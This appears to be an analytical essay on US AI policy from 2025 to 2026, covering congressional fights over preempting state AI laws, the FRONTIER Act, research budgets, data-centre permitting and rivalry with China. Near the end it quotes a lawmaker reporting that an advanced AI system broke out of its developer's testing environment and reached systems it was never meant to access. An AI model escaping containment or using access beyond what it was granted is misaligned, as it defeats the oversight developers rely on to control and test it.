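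Beyer gave examples of what the states were doing. Colorado was trying to stop AI from discriminating in hiring, California wanted transparency about AI models, New York required companies to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, and Florida was acting against apps that make sexualised images of children. He said Congress had passed only one of about 80 bipartisan proposals from the House's AI task force. He asked Kratsios what part of the Constitution let the director of OSTP overrule state legislatures. Kratsios replied that the decision belonged to the commerce secretary, who would consult him, which matches the order.

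Trump's exceptions would protect Florida's law from the national framework but not Colorado's, which the order singles out for criticism. Yet Beyer was open to preemption in principle. He said that once the country had a meaningful national framework, he didn't want "chaos at the state levels". Jay Obernolte, who chaired the hearing, wanted separate federal and state "lanes", with Congress setting the boundary. He and Beyer differed mostly on what should happen before Congress acted.

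State laws can't explain why the American lead narrowed, because they came too late. China's lag shrank most during 2024, the year before the states passed those hundred laws. California's law on catastrophic risks took effect two weeks before Kratsios testified, and Colorado's had not yet taken effect. The laws might still slow American developers, but the narrowing is not evidence that they will. A smaller lead does strengthen the case for a national framework in one respect, because if state rules did cause delays, a country six months ahead would have less time to lose than one two years ahead.

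### From a White House outline to the FRONTIER Act

Congress had already refused twice in 2025 to block state AI laws. According to Fisher Phillips, a budget bill contained a ten-year pause on them, which supporters cut to five years before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The vote shows that this version had little support, but it is weaker evidence that senators opposed preemption in general, because the bill offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, voted to remove the pause but still supported a moratorium that December, according to S&P Global (2025).

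The second attempt failed because Republicans were divided. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that House majority leader Steve Scalise did not think the annual defence bill was the best place for preemption. Prominent Trump supporters, attorneys general and state lawmakers also opposed it. Trump signed his order soon afterwards.

At the January hearing Kratsios gave no date for his draft law and few details. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* noted that he had promised to work with Congress "over the next weeks and months" without saying what the standard would cover. The White House gave details on 20 March in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which advised Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising a developer when someone else misuses its model. States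 would keep general laws against fraud and harm to children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

The document contained few duties for developers outside child protection. The White House opposed any new federal regulator and preferred to leave AI to existing agencies and industry standards. Kratsios had taken the same view in January, saying that the Food and Drug Administration should keep regulating medical AI and the aviation authorities should keep regulating drones. The White House wanted national security agencies to have enough expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the risks. Under this outline, California would lose its law on catastrophic risks and Congress would not have to pass an equivalent, which is roughly what Lofgren had objected to in January.

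*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, stressed that the framework was a non-binding list of recommendations. Republicans were not united behind it. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* (2026) described a sweeping alternative from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

Obernolte took longer but brought in Democrats. On 4 June he and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The legal think tank LawAI wrote that he had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption. Trahan wrote that she was moved by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, so fear of a new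 American model did more to make a bipartisan bill possible than the progress of Chinese models.

The draft still met opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026).

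On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill from the same project, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them, manage their risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. The duties would depend on the developer's size. Franklin said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill covered only a "handful of companies" and left start-ups alone. That scope would address Kratsios's worry about small companies while still regulating frontier models.

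| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year pause, later cut to five | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Defence bill | Federal preemption | Congress left it out |
| March 2026 | White House framework | No state regulation of AI development, with no end date | Advice to Congress only |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | No state regulation of AI development for three years | Sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
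| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No state regulation of AI development for three years | No House vote by mid-September |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found members of Congress more willing to regulate than before but saw no quick way forward. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) explained why. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. A bill strong enough for Cantwell would therefore have been hard for Trump to accept.

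The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thought the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. Eleven months after Kratsios asked for clarity, Congress had not passed a national framework, and the one it eventually passes may be stricter than he wanted.

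### Whether developers got clarity

The administration itself added to the uncertainty. In early June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

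In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the voluntary system. A company finishing a model that month knew the government might take the model off the market but could not look up what would lead officials to do so. A licensing law would at least specify what a developer had to submit, how long the government could take and how to appeal.

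Officials may have had good security reasons, since the newest American models had become much better at hacking. But the action against Anthropic kept two frontier models from customers for 19 days, and none of the state laws that members discussed in January had had a comparable effect. If developers most needed clarity to stay ahead, the federal government was by then creating more doubt than the states were.

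A review period would also narrow the US lead. If every American model waited 30 days and Chinese models did not, a six-month Chinese lag measured by release dates would fall to five months. The real loss would be smaller, because developers could keep using their new models for research during the review, and Chinese companies that distil American models would have to wait for them too.

### Research money, the Genesis Mission and small reactors

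Franklin, who also sits on the committee that writes House spending bills, asked Kratsios which programmes Congress should protect. Kratsios named the Genesis Mission, which he called the administration's biggest priority, and demonstration projects for small modular reactors, which are nuclear plants that companies could build largely in factories. He also told Brian Babin that the government had to keep investing in AI research.

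Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. It combines the government's scientific data with the Department of Energy's supercomputers, so that AI can help design experiments, run simulations and predict results. More than 20 companies had joined by the time of the hearing. Kratsios wanted money for it and rules that would let other agencies share their data. The goal, he said, was to double the output of American research and development within a decade. Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year:

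1.072^10 ≈ 2

He did not say how he would measure output. Counts of papers, patents and new drugs would all give different results, and AI could double the number of papers without doubling what scientists learn.

Genesis has little to do with the gap in frontier models, because it is meant to use AI in science rather than to build better AI. It fits better with Ding's emphasis on spreading technology. Small reactors would take even longer to help. Kratsios said the Army expected to have one working at a military site by 2028, and commercial plants would probably take longer.

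Democrats on the panel were more concerned about the administration's cuts. Haley Stevens said its 2026 budget proposal would cut $325 million and 500 jobs from NIST. McKenzie put the proposed cut at 28%. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said that NIST had fired more than 400 people and that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had lost over a third of its staff. He asked how this fitted with the administration's drive to recruit technologists. Kratsios called the two "separate issues". He said he wasn't familiar with the firings at NIST, but defended reorganising agencies to suit their legal duties and the president's goals.

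Valerie Foushee of North Carolina asked about SMART USA, an institute in her district that the Commerce Department had stopped funding the month before. The $285 million project was going to use AI and digital twins (detailed computer models of real machines) to improve chipmaking. More than 120 companies and universities had joined, including Nvidia. Foushee pointed out that the AI Action Plan itself calls for more AI in chip factories. Kratsios said he didn't know the details and promised to ask the commerce secretary. He argued that Trump had done more than any other president to bring chip manufacturing to the United States, but he did not explain why the department had cancelled this award.

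Kratsios's general answer on budgets was that AI was "the one area" where the administration had kept its proposed funding consistent while trying to shrink the rest. This may well be accurate, but it answers only part of the criticism, because AI research also depends on mathematicians, computer scientists and students whose grants do not have "AI" in the title. He had also told the committee that the shrinking lead called for "renewed effort", and steady funding is at most the same effort as before.

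NIST also houses CAISI, the government's main source of evidence on the size of the lead. Obernolte asked whether Congress should give CAISI a permanent legal basis, so that a new president would not have to start again. Kratsios called its work very important and said it should focus on standards, but he did not say whether he wanted such a law. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have written existing federal programmes into law, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported.

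Congress rejected most of the cuts. The compromise spending bill before the Senate in the week of the hearing dropped the $325 million reduction, according to Roll Call, and McKenzie expected roughly level funding for NIST. Trump signed the package later in January. It gave NSF about $8.75 billion, some 3% less than the year before, although he had proposed cutting the agency by more than half. The Department of Energy's Office of Science, which supports much of the computing and research behind Genesis, received $8.4 billion, more than the roughly $7.1 billion the administration had requested. Level funding did not bring back the staff who had left.

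Of the three requests, research funding is the most clearly linked to a measured decline, since the American lead in influential papers and leading researchers has shrunk. But federal money can't reverse all of this, because companies are publishing less and more Chinese graduates are staying in China. It also makes almost no difference to the competition in compute, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $2 billion a day in 2026. The proposed NIST cut equals roughly four hours of that spending. Public money matters more for work that companies have less reason to fund, such as training students and testing models independently.

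### Permits and power

Kratsios said the country needed permitting reform, among other things, to relieve its power bottleneck. When Franklin asked which federal laws caused the worst delays, Kratsios said it "never can hurt to take a look" at the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. But he thought that most of the obstacles were state and local, and that the administration had done everything it could at the federal level. If so, Congress could do little to speed up construction unless it overrode local decisions.

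In his December order, Trump told Kratsios to leave state laws on data centres alone, apart from general permitting reforms. The March framework would also let states keep the zoning laws that decide where data centres go. The White House therefore proposed to override the states on how companies develop AI models, although there is little evidence of delay there. It proposed mostly to respect their choices on construction, where its own science adviser saw most of the obstacles.

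Local opposition probably explains much of this. Sarah McBride told Kratsios that countless people in Delaware were worried about data centres straining their water and energy supplies and raising their bills. She wanted federal support for liquid cooling, which she said could cut energy use by up to 90%. Kratsios liked the idea but expected companies to have plenty of reason to pay for more efficient equipment themselves. On bills, he said Trump wanted technology companies to cover the cost of their own expansion, and that Microsoft had promised that week to pay all the generation costs of its new data centres.

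Kratsios also credited federal energy regulators with letting data centres generate their own electricity without drawing on the grid, which he said had been "banned" under Biden. "Banned" overstates it, because Elon Musk's xAI was already running gas turbines at its Memphis data centre in 2024. But the rules for data centres sharing a site with an existing power plant were unclear, and clearer ones could save developers years of waiting.

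In March the White House asked Congress to speed up federal permits so that developers could build or buy power on site, and to make sure that households did not pay more as a result. The House acted first on household costs. The day before Saxena published the count of stalled AI bills, it passed a bill requiring state utility regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need, though regulators could still reject the idea. The bill did not address how fast companies can build.

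The infrastructure request makes more sense as a way to keep the American lead in compute than as a response to a narrowing lead, because the lead in compute did not narrow between 2020 and 2024. A power shortage could eventually leave American chips idle, which is a better reason for faster permits than anything Kratsios said about 2020 and 2024.

### Rivalry with China as an argument against regulation

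Many critics suspect that officials use China as an excuse to protect AI companies from regulation. Abiri named his paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* after the result he fears. At the hearing, Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, called the proposed moratorium on state laws a "handout to billionaire tech bros".

Some evidence supports this suspicion. Sacks warned against regulation both when he thought the United States was ahead and when he thought it might lose. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that a moratorium on AI development would mean "we will lose our edge to China". He may have been right, but the FRONTIER Act would not impose a moratorium. Its main duties are to disclose, assess and report, and China's progress is a weak objection to those unless they greatly delay new models.

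But officials who always favor light regulation may be sincere, since it could be the right policy both for a country that is comfortably ahead and for one that is falling behind. The administration was also willing to take Anthropic's best models off the market, which is hard to explain if its only aim was to protect AI companies.

Delay does real harm, though nobody has measured it well. S&P Global cited an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The association represents technology companies, and its figure looks very high. It comes to $60 billion a year, nearly three times the total federal AI contracts and grants that Stanford HAI counted from 2013 to 2024. Most of the saving would have to come from something other than cheaper AI for the government, such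 as faster economic growth. Delay can also do harm unrelated to China. Mike Kennedy, a family doctor, told Kratsios that AI could provide better care at lower cost, and patients would lose out if rules kept a good medical AI system off the market.

Waiting to regulate has risks too. In January, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked Kratsios how he was planning for AI systems that improve themselves. Kratsios favoured funding research, but thought that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good. Six months later, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, helped introduce the FRONTIER Act. She said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to access.

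China's experience is a reason to doubt that every regulation makes a country fall behind in AI. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to register many public chatbots with regulators before launching them. Those rules mostly concern political content and probably delayed developers somewhat, but Chinese models did most of their catching up while the rules were in force.
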